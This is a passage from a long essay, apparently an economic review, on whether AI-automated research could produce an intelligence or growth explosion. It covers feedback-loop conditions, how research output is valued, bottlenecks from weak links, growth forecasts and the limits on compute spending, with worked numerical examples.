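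At that elasticity, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by at most about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks, 370 if it can do 90%, and 130,000 if it can do 99%. This limit rises steeply as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, even if that share never reaches zero. Whether AI progress can sustain its acceleration therefore depends on how fast the human share shrinks compared with how fast new ideas get harder to find.

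Tadepalli derives two requirements for a software-driven explosion. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the ceiling and the supply of AI labour from the same chips. He calls the first effect the capability return and the second the efficiency return. Neither return can make up for the other. If AI labour grows but the ceiling doesn't, many AI researchers end up waiting for a few people, and if only the ceiling rises, the laboratory spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

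He estimates the capability return from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. That horizon has doubled every four to seven months. He combines this trend with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, and gets a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency return is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

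An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty. The rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency is again the input modellers most need to measure. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

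The 49% comes from Tadepalli's model, which includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. He says his conditions don't cover shortages of training or experiment compute, which could only make an explosion harder. His condition also concerns the long run, when AI does nearly everything, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop today. The two results are compatible because a loop could easily be too weak now and strong enough later.

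### Spurts that run out

Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, especially parts where results are easy to check. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and AI makes the first ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, so efficiency improves 1.8-fold. Even if the first stage then needed no compute at all, the total would fall only to 50. Progress looks explosive while the first stage is improving, but stalls when the second uses nearly all the compute.

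Some kinds of improvement also have a hard limit. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, further improvement can at most double its speed. Changes to a model's architecture have no such obvious limit, but testing them is much more expensive.

Running out of ways to improve training data could also end a spurt of AI progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what counts as algorithmic progress is better data. Developers can probably benefit only once from filtering out bad training text. But AI systems may be able to build practice tasks for training later models, and nobody yet knows how much progress those tasks can produce.

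### The loop through the economy

So far we have assumed a fixed number of chips. But the money earned from better AI can buy more chips, and this part of the loop matters most for an argument about investment.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include it. The total now has three parts, which again have to add up to more than one:

- The research loop is the same product as before, in which better algorithms make AI better at improving algorithms.
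- In the training loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable. It needs no improvement in algorithms.
- In the research-spending loop, the extra output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

The formula assumes that each kind of compute eventually grows in proportion to output. Cunningham and colleagues leave the estimation for later work, but their baseline figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose each ECI point raises output by y%. The training loop then contributes 0.065 × y, leaving data aside. With a return to research of 1 and a weight of 64% on experiment compute, the research-spending loop contributes about 0.042 × y. The research loop contributes 0.56, so the total passes one when y is about 4%.

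The world economy is currently far from gaining 4% in output per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. At the recent pace of ECI gains, that is roughly 0.02% per point, less than a hundredth of the required 4%.

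The answer is very different for a single AI company. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If capability rises by 11 to 16 points over the same year, revenue grows by 7–10% per point, well above 4%. This calculation attributes all the growth to capability, though some surely came from customers discovering existing products. A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, which the whole industry can't do. Still, the calculation shows why the loop could speed up AI progress at the leading companies years before it appears in GDP. That speedup depends heavily on the supply of compute keeping up with spending.

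Davidson and colleagues provide the general theory behind this extension. Their model includes technological feedback loops between research sectors, such as software and hardware, and an economic feedback loop through output. Growth becomes explosive if these loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises the flow of new ideas in its own sector by 0.7% and in the other sector by 0.4%. Neither sector can accelerate alone, since 0.7 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, the flow of ideas in each rises by 1.1% and the two accelerate together, which a study that measures only software would miss.

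In their simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In these models, a singularity is a point in time at which the equations give infinite output. Four assumptions do most of the work:

- Software research is fully automated, so the six years start from an achievement that no laboratory has reached.
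- AI researchers perform as well as people, and better algorithms increase their number in proportion.
- Past trends in AI progress are a good guide to how productive research will be, although much of that progress may have depended on growing training runs.
- Automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough that bottlenecks don't overturn the result.

Other economists disagree most about that last assumption. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model to historical evidence in which the production of both goods and ideas is gradually automated. Growth accelerates in their model too, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold growth back.

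The two results are compatible because the modellers agree about the mechanism. With weak links, the outcome depends on how fast AI automates the last human tasks, and the only historical precedent is slow automation. If AI automates tasks at the pace of earlier machines, Jones and Tonetti's result should hold. METR's time horizons give some reason to expect a faster pace in software, but they provide little evidence about laboratories, factories or building sites.

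Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion in their review of the economics of full automation. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. So the strongest case for a very large economic return depends on AI that can do most work, not just improve itself in a laboratory.

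### How long each cycle takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the next one easier. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new AI model before it can help with research. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it.

Suppose the rate of improvement equals the square of the current level, which starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, the level reaches infinity after one unit of time. If gains arrive only at the end of each cycle, and a cycle takes one unit of time, the level goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of cycles.

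The same holds for any equation if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of cycles then fit into a finite period. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a singularity requires capability to grow without limit over repeated cycles, and the cycles to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The cycles shorten quickly enough if each takes half as long as the one before. But if the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

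Ord illustrates the first case with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which each time AI researchers double the speed of computers, they halve the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. Computers still become sixteen times as fast in the first three years and nine months. After that, they get sixteen times faster every year, but growth no longer accelerates.

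This is a good objection to the word "singularity", and it applies to the six-year result of Davidson and colleagues, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea of rapid acceleration. Ord himself doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and most people would call a jump from 1 to 1,806 in four cycles an explosion. Some loops are also far shorter than a full training run. An AI system could rewrite the software that connects a model to its tools, or adjust a trained model, without waiting for the next generation. It is unclear whether such quick changes can add up to as much as a new model, and the apple-picking model suggests they run out early.

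The length of each research cycle also limits what money can achieve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues, but includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Above the threshold, a small gain in capability grows from one cycle to the next. With a loop strength of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much the laboratory spends on research during each cycle.

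In the simplest version of this model, extra compute or staff speeds up progress but doesn't move the loop closer to the threshold. Burtsev therefore warns that fast progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because it can also come from heavy spending. Progress can also look ordinary for a while after a loop crosses the threshold. Laboratories that copy one another's improvements could cross the threshold as a group even while each remains below it, as software and hardware do in the example above.

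Limits on parallel work could constrain progress even before the delay does. One way to model these limits is Philip Trammell's alternative to the Jones law, in which existing algorithms limit how much new effort can achieve. In a simple case, researchers could improve their algorithms by at most a fixed percentage each month, because each improvement depends on finishing earlier ones. A million extra AI researchers would then raise the rate of improvement to that limit but no higher. Growth could speed up until it reached the limit, and would then be exponential.

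How reassuring this is depends on where the limit lies, which nobody has measured. If the limit allowed progress at ten times today's pace, algorithms that now improve threefold a year would improve about 59,000-fold a year. If it allowed only twice today's pace, they would improve ninefold a year, and most of the AI researchers a laboratory could run would have nothing useful to do.

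## How research output is given an economic value

A laboratory can improve its algorithms quickly without showing that the improvement was worth its cost. Economists value a research result in four main ways: by the compute it saves, the revenue it brings in, the paid work it lets AI take over, or the amount it adds to productivity growth across the economy.

Suppose a laboratory spends $500 million a year on final training runs and $4.5 billion on experiments, and earns $10 billion a year from customers. Its researchers then find a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of any given capability.

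### Compute saved and revenue gained

If the laboratory keeps training the same models, it saves $250 million a year on final runs. If the method also halves the cost of experiments, the laboratory saves another $2.25 billion a year. These savings count only for as long as the laboratory would otherwise have gone without the method. If a rival would have published the same idea eight months later, the discovery is worth eight months of savings, which is about $170 million for final runs alone or $1.7 billion with experiments included.

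This calculation requires only the laboratory's bills and a guess about its rivals. But training compute has kept growing four- to fivefold a year while algorithms improved, so laboratories evidently spend their savings on training better models. The value of the compute saved is therefore a minimum estimate of what the research is worth, because the laboratory could have kept the money instead of spending it on better models.

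We can value the better model using two figures from the calibration of the research loop: doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and AI companies' revenue has recently grown by 7–10% per point. The laboratory would therefore earn roughly $3.5–5.5 billion more a year. If serving the extra demand costs half of that, it would keep about $1.8–2.8 billion.

The estimate is probably too high, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Some of the new customers would also come from rivals, and what they pay the laboratory is more than the economy gains, which is only the difference in quality between the two models. But revenue also understates the benefit in some ways, because competitors will copy the method and most customers pay less than the model is worth to them.

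### Work automated and faster growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, values automation with Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total factor productivity equals the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If the laboratory's new model took over tasks worth 1% of a $30 trillion economy and did them 30% more cheaply, productivity would rise by 0.3%, or $90 billion a year.

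That is far more than the laboratory could earn from the discovery, but the 1% and the 30% are made up. Real figures would require knowing which jobs 4.5 more ECI points make possible, how many firms would use the model for them, and what checking its work would cost. The theorem is still useful for testing forecasts. Acemoglu cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI will raise world GDP by 7% over a decade. If all of that came from cheaper tasks, AI would have to cut costs by, for example, 35% on a fifth of all work.

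Valuing a discovery by its effect on growth requires knowing how long the effect lasts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the example of the light bulb, which sped up productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. Other technologies, especially those that help people invent more things, speed up growth for longer.

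Faster growth can be worth much more than a higher level of output. In a $30 trillion economy that grows by 2% a year, with future output discounted at 5%, a permanent 1% rise in the level of output is worth $10 trillion today. Raising the growth rate from 2% to 2.1% forever is worth about $34 trillion, although output takes about ten years to become 1% higher than it would have been.

Halving training compute is by itself a one-time gain in efficiency, like the light bulb. It could raise growth for longer if the better models made later research more productive, in AI or in other fields. An economist who values a discovery as a permanent increase in growth is assuming that the models will have this effect.

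### Narrow and broad capability

A laboratory may measure the halving on text prediction or coding problems, while customers want help with a legal dispute or a delayed shipment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so that research can speed up even if broad capability hardly changes.

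Write g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_B for the growth rate of broad capability, and ε (epsilon) for the percentage gain in broad capability from 1% more efficiency. Then:

g_B = ε × g_A

Faster algorithmic progress speeds up broad capability only if ε doesn't fall too quickly. Let S, the total strength of the research loop, be the percentage by which the flow of discoveries rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and let z be the percentage change in ε for the same gain. Algorithmic progress accelerates if S is above 1, but broad capability accelerates only if S + z is above 1.

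Suppose S is 1.3 and z is −0.5. By the time algorithms are 16 times as efficient, the laboratory measures them improving 2.3 times as fast as at the start. But ε has fallen to a quarter of its original value, so broad capability, which is the progress customers see, is growing at only 57% of its original pace.

The likely cause is that AI can check its results more easily in some kinds of work than in others. Nobody can score a business strategy the way a laboratory times a training run. Data for training AI on broader work may also be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

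Their best guess for z is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over a very wide range. This trend is weak evidence about broad capability, because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score. ε could therefore be falling for the work that customers pay for, even if ECI scores keep rising steadily.

Narrow progress may also spill over into other work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while working to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm would help in almost any job. An economist who uses a single capability score assumes that such spillovers are strong enough to keep ε steady.

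### How one slow task limits the value of a fast one

Even broadly capable AI can have a small effect on output if some necessary tasks remain slow. Suppose each bridge an engineering firm builds needs 30 hours of design and 20 hours of site inspection, for a total of 50 hours, and the firm's staff can do either job.

| Change | Hours per bridge | Bridges built, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
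| None | 50 | 1 |
| Design 10 times as fast | 23 | 2.17 times |
| Design 100 times as fast | 20.3 | 2.46 times |
| Design takes no time | 20 | 2.5 times |

Making design ten times as fast more than doubles output, but a further tenfold speedup adds only 13% because inspection has become the bottleneck. Doubling the speed of inspection would have raised output by 25% at the start, but raises it by 77% once design is ten times as fast.

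The value of research depends on where the bottleneck is. The first tenfold gain in design software cuts design from 60% of the firm's hours to 13%, so a laboratory that keeps improving the software is working on a shrinking share of its customer's costs. Valuing the second tenfold gain by the results of the first would greatly overestimate it.

For the whole economy, the limit again depends on the elasticity of substitution and on whether displaced workers move to other tasks. The following table assumes that AI makes half of all inputs unlimited and that all tasks are equally productive at the start. The results are calculated with the constant-elasticity function.

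| Elasticity of substitution | Output if displaced workers leave work | Output if they do the remaining tasks equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Two-thirds | 4 times | 8 times |

Economists who agree that AI will do half of all work can still disagree about whether output will rise by 19% or eightfold. The last column is optimistic for real workplaces because displaced workers, such as accountants, can't immediately do a nurse's job or substitute for equipment such as a crane.

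### Jones's weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that these inventions may all have been needed just to keep growth at that rate.

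Jones then points out that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The final step is to estimate what unlimited AI in one part of the economy would add to GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. According to seminar notes by Balsinde (2026) on Jones's work with Christopher Tonetti, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%. Conversable Economist describes a broader illustration in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 if the displaced workers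 do nothing else, so the figure reflects a rather severe bottleneck.

Jones considers both rapid acceleration and "business as usual" possible over the next 25 to 30 years and expects something in between, according to 冷眸's (2026) Chinese translation of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来*. If AI eventually automates nearly all weak links, annual growth could exceed 5%. The translation includes a disclosure that Anthropic approached Jones once the article was in proof, and that he went on leave from Stanford to work for the company from 30 June 2026.

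The historical argument is the weaker part of his case. Electricity and the internet each automated some tasks but left people with plenty of others, so their record can't show what happens when machines can do almost everything. The software calculation is harder to dismiss, because AI has so far made its clearest gains in software. But the calculation values only the software the economy buys now. Very cheap software might also allow new products or speed up research in other fields, and today's 2% includes neither.

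Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where every task improves at the pace of computer chips. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes production bottlenecks.

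### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Forecasts from the AI industry are much higher than the historical growth rate of 2% a year. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that 30% or more is possible within a decade. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

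They recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before discussing growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6% a year. If the faster rate continued for another 15 years, people would be a hundred times as rich as today. An apparently modest forecast of 15% therefore implies a very large change, though this doesn't prove that such rapid growth is impossible.

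Moll and Imas agree that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. They argue that this requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
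- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

As automated goods become cheap, they take up less of people's budgets, and growth depends increasingly on the remaining goods. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that richer people spend more on relationships, status and exclusivity, and that human providers are part of what they want to buy. A restaurant, for example, may keep its waiters after robots can carry the plates. A growing share of spending would then go to slow-growing work, even if AI could technically do it.

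This is a good reason to expect growth to lag behind capabilities, but it doesn't establish a figure of 4–5%. Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests their opponents' higher forecasts better than their own baseline.

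Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists and AI experts on what would happen if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast by 2030. Respondents still expected annual GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

Anthropic's economists, with Jones among them, tried to connect capabilities to growth more explicitly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the American economy up to 2030 as AI automates cognitive work. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports how far GDP in 2030 exceeds a path without AI in each scenario:

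- With an impact comparable to the internet, GDP is 1.6% higher.
- If AI can perform half of all knowledge work and firms adopt it for part of that work, GDP is 8.3% higher.
- If AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and firms adopt it rapidly, GDP is 32.4% higher and growth reaches 15% a year.

The middle scenario is the most informative for an investor. In it, AI can do half of all knowledge work, which would be an extraordinary research achievement, but output is less than 10% higher by 2030. The 15% figure requires AI that repeatedly improves itself and businesses that reorganise almost immediately.

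### Labour that grows like capital

The strongest argument for explosive growth is that AI could serve as a new kind of labour force. Firms can build more machines but not more people, so each additional machine eventually adds less output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to substitute broadly for people would remove this limit, because firms could expand their workforce by buying more chips.

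In the earlier workshop example, output is the square root of the product of the number of machines and the number of workers. With 100 of each, the workshop makes 100 units. Doubling only the machines raises output to about 141, while doubling both raises it to 200. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the owner needs only money to double both.

If output can be reinvested in AI workers as well as machines, growth no longer needs to fade. Suppose every $100 of machines and AI workers produces $50 of output a year. The owners reinvest 40% of that, or $20, while $5 of equipment wears out. The stock and its output then both grow by 15% a year without any new inventions. A larger workforce can also find more ideas, which all workers can use at once. Doubling all the inputs would then more than double output, so growth would keep speeding up.

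Erdil and Besiroglu identify two further sources of rapid growth: how quickly an AI workforce could expand, and the jump in output when many tasks become automated over a short period. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly fully automated factories, mines and power plants could reproduce themselves. By this estimate, the economy could double in about a year with today's production methods if production were concentrated in the industries that matter most for this growth. That is a maximum, because consumers would have to accept an economy devoted largely to building more of itself.

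The Foundation for American Innovation's response, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), describes models of AI-driven explosive growth as useful thought experiments with methodological limits. Their results depend on how broadly AI can replace human workers. If it can replace only office workers, firms can expand design work but not physical inspection, and diminishing returns come back. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, though this result depends on the model's assumptions about bottlenecks.

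Erdil and Besiroglu can accept the arithmetic of weak links, but they have to show that AI and robots will remove nearly all of those links. Moll and Imas's claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years, so fast growth later in the century would be compatible with both views.

### Research against broad automation

If the largest gains require AI to do most kinds of work, research may account for only a small part of AI's value. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this for Epoch AI in *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025). Research is a small part of the economy, and a researcher's job includes practical work that reasoning alone can't replace. AI that could do the whole job could probably do many other jobs too.

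A rough calculation suggests that AI could directly save more by lowering the cost of work across the economy than by lowering the cost of research alone. Research and development takes about 3% of American output, while pay for all kinds of work takes roughly 60%. If AI halved the cost of all research, the direct saving would be 1.5% of output, compared with 15% if it halved the cost of half of all paid work.

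But a saving on research costs leaves out what the research is worth to everyone else. Benjamin Jones and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers estimated this in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They treat a year's research spending as the price of a year's productivity growth, which raises output permanently. The benefit for each dollar is then:

growth rate / (discount rate × share of output spent on research)

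With growth of 1.5%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 3% of output, each dollar spent on research brings $10 of benefits. Jones and Summers also allow for delays and for the equipment that new ideas require. Even with conservative assumptions, they find it hard to get an estimate below about $4 of benefits per dollar.

Their approach compares total costs with total benefits, so it doesn't need to trace who copied whom. But it gives an average return, and an investor needs the marginal one. If λ in the Jones law is 0.5, 1% more research brings only 0.5% more discoveries at first, so an average return of $10 per dollar means the next dollar returns about $5. The estimate also covers research of every kind over many decades, so it can't show that another billion dollars of AI experiments would return as much.

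If each dollar spent on research returns $5 to society, spending the 1.5% saving on more research would be worth about 7.5% of a year's output. That is still only half the 15% from broad automation in the example. High social returns are also one reason a planner would invest more in research than a company would.

### What households and national accounts show so far

Some of the gains from AI go to users without becoming revenue. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) ran online choice experiments to find out how much money people would want for giving up AI chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues report that the estimated benefit to consumers substantially exceeds AI companies' revenue.

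A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would give it up only for $100 a month gains $80 a month that GDP doesn't count. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so experiments that measure value this way can overstate the benefit. They also measure the value of the whole chatbot, but to value our laboratory's discovery, an economist would need to know how much more people would demand to give up the new model than the old one.

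Growth figures can also miss gains in health. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives may be worth more than AI's entire effect on output. If so, valuing medical research by its contribution to GDP would leave out most of its benefit.

AI's effects on measured productivity remain small. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the recent pickup in American productivity to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They nevertheless think large and lasting effects are likely, because adoption is growing quickly and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

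American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder, which shows growth of only 0.2% over the year. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and because they cover different periods and use different methods, the gap between them can't all be attributed to people and machines being run harder.

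Bank of America's economists estimate AI's current effect at 0.1% and expect the eventual productivity boom to be ten times as large (Fortune, 2026). Even if AI added 0.1% to output every year, each ECI point would add less than 0.01% at the recent pace of progress. The economy-wide feedback loop would need each point to add roughly 4%.

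## What limits the shift of resources into compute

AI research needs chips, buildings and electricity, which take time to supply even if the research is worth far more than it costs. A model used to recommend an investment therefore needs a rule for how fast money moves into compute. Modellers assume a path for spending, set spending as a share of income, or have a decision-maker in the model choose spending by weighing costs against gains.

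### Spending that follows an assumed path

Davidson's 2023 model assumes that chip spending doubles every three years. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he explains that he arrived at this rate by asking how quickly the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could, and by collecting some rough comparisons.

| Comparison | Growth a year | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
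| Revenue of the whole semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Chip factories, if their number doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson considered the industry-wide figure the least informative, because demand for chips would be much higher once investors understood what AI could do. The midpoints of the other three ranges average about 22%, a continuous growth rate equivalent to about 25% over a full year. He would be surprised by a true rate below 10% or above 40%, and he describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

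Spending on the largest training run at first grows faster than chip production, about 2.6-fold a year, because developers give that run a growing fraction of the world's chips. Once the fraction reaches a practical maximum of around 10%, spending can grow only as fast as chip production.

Actual spending has grown much faster than 25% a year. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion.

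This doesn't necessarily refute Davidson's estimate. The market for AI chips was already growing by about 30% a year when he wrote, and he thought this was probably because AI chips were displacing other products in existing factories. That kind of growth can be very fast, but it ends when there is little left to displace. His 22% estimate is for growth from building new factories, which is slower. It was too low for the past few years, but could still be reasonable for the 2030s.

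### Spending as a share of income

When Cunningham and colleagues add the wider economy to their feedback loop, they assume instead that investment in compute is a fixed share of output, as in Robert Solow's growth model. If that share is 1%, an economy that produces $100 trillion spends $1 trillion on compute. When output grows to $103 trillion, it spends $1.03 trillion.

This rule keeps spending within what the economy can afford, but it can't describe a boom in which the share rises. The four companies' capital spending rose from about $410 billion to a planned $725 billion in one year, while the world economy grew by a few per cent, so almost all of the increase came from a larger share. The rule works better for a single AI company whose revenue is tripling each year, though investors still fund much of the spending.

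### Spending as a choice

In *GATE*, a planner chooses how much to invest by comparing what compute costs today with what it adds to later consumption. Other models use a company that maximises its profit. In *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a developer chooses how capable to make its AI, and greater capability requires more energy.

Let x be capability, which ranges from 0 to a maximum of 1 for the current generation of methods. Suppose energy costs 80x² and customers pay 100x. Profit is then 100x − 80x², which is highest when x is 0.625. If the price of energy doubles, the developer cuts x to about 0.31.

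Now suppose that customers pay 100x². After energy costs of 80x², profit is 20x², so the developer raises x to its maximum of 1. A 10% rise in the energy price doesn't change that decision, but if energy costs rise above 100x², the developer builds nothing. So higher energy prices reduce investment gradually only if energy needs grow faster than the value of capability. Gui and Dai think that near today's frontier, value may grow at least as fast as energy needs, which suggests that higher electricity prices alone won't do much to restrain the leading laboratories.

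The model covers a single period, so it shows how far a developer wants to shift resources into compute but not how long building that compute takes. Economists add an adjustment cost to model the pace.

### Why building twice as fast costs more than twice as much

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of building up capital or compute quickly. It includes overtime, rush orders, mistakes by newly hired staff, and chips that sit in a warehouse until a data centre has power. A simple quadratic formula for the total cost C is:

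C = I + (h/2) × I²/K

I is the value of the new compute at normal prices, K is the value of the existing stock, and h sets how much extra it costs to build quickly. Suppose the stock is worth $1 trillion and h is 2. Adding $500 billion of compute in a year costs $500 billion plus $250 billion for the speed, or $750 billion. Adding $1 trillion in a year costs $1 trillion plus another $1 trillion for the speed, or $2 trillion, which is about 2.7 times as much for twice the compute.

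The formula also determines how fast an investor should build. The next dollar's worth of compute costs 1 + h × I/K dollars, so the investor keeps building until this equals what that compute is worth once installed. If each dollar's worth of chips is worth $2 once it is running, the best pace in the example is $500 billion a year. If h were zero, any value above $1 would justify building everything immediately. The recommended investment therefore depends heavily on h, which is hard to estimate for an expansion with no precedent.

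Part of the extra cost of buying compute quickly may also be income for suppliers. If a rush of orders lets chip makers charge double for the same chips, buyers pay more but the economy uses no extra labour or materials. A company should therefore count the full price, while a planner for the whole economy should count only the extra resources used.

Investors also have reason to go slowly when they don't know what a larger system will achieve. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites the disbelief that met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024. Investors would rather scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each one, so longer construction times slow the expansion. A thousandfold expansion takes six years if each tenfold step takes two years (3.2-fold growth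 a year), and twelve years if each step takes four (1.8-fold growth a year).

### When spending reaches the limits of world output

Rising budgets have been the largest source of growth in AI training. In his slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that the effective compute of the largest training run grew about tenfold a year over the previous decade. Higher spending multiplied it by 3.2 each year, better algorithms by 2.5 and cheaper compute by 1.3.

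Budgets can't keep growing this fast. If the four companies' capital spending continued to rise by 77% a year, it would go from $725 billion in 2026 to $2.3 trillion in 2028, $7.1 trillion in 2030 and $12.6 trillion in 2031. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so their spending would pass a tenth of it in about five years. Not all of that spending goes on AI, but the total also leaves out every other company.

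Davidson limits annual spending on compute to 10% of output. He starts from the roughly 60% of output that people earn in wages, since an economy that uses AI in place of human brains might pay a similar share to rent chips. He then lowers this figure, partly because running AI has other costs and partly because a shortage of physical inputs could hold down what AI workers earn.

The exact limit hardly matters at these growth rates, because a limit of 30% would be reached less than two years later than a limit of 10%. At Davidson's slower assumed rate of about 25% a year, the four companies would take 12 or 13 years to reach a tenth of today's world output.

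Once spending reaches its maximum share of output, it can grow only as fast as output. Suppose output grows by 4% a year and the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every three years. Compute purchases would then grow by about 31% a year, compared with 123% when spending was growing by 77% a year. For spending to keep growing by 77% a year at a constant share of output, the world economy would have to grow at that rate too, far above even the 30% that some optimists expect.

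Cunningham and colleagues warn that we could "run out of GDP" because productivity may grow too slowly to support continued growth in AI research budgets. One of them, Basil Halperin, is developing the argument in *Running Out of GDP*, which they listed as forthcoming in September 2026. The arithmetic makes a slowdown in spending very likely by the early 2030s. Whether AI progress also slows depends on how much of it comes from compute.

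### AI progress under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much progress would slow. They measure it by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
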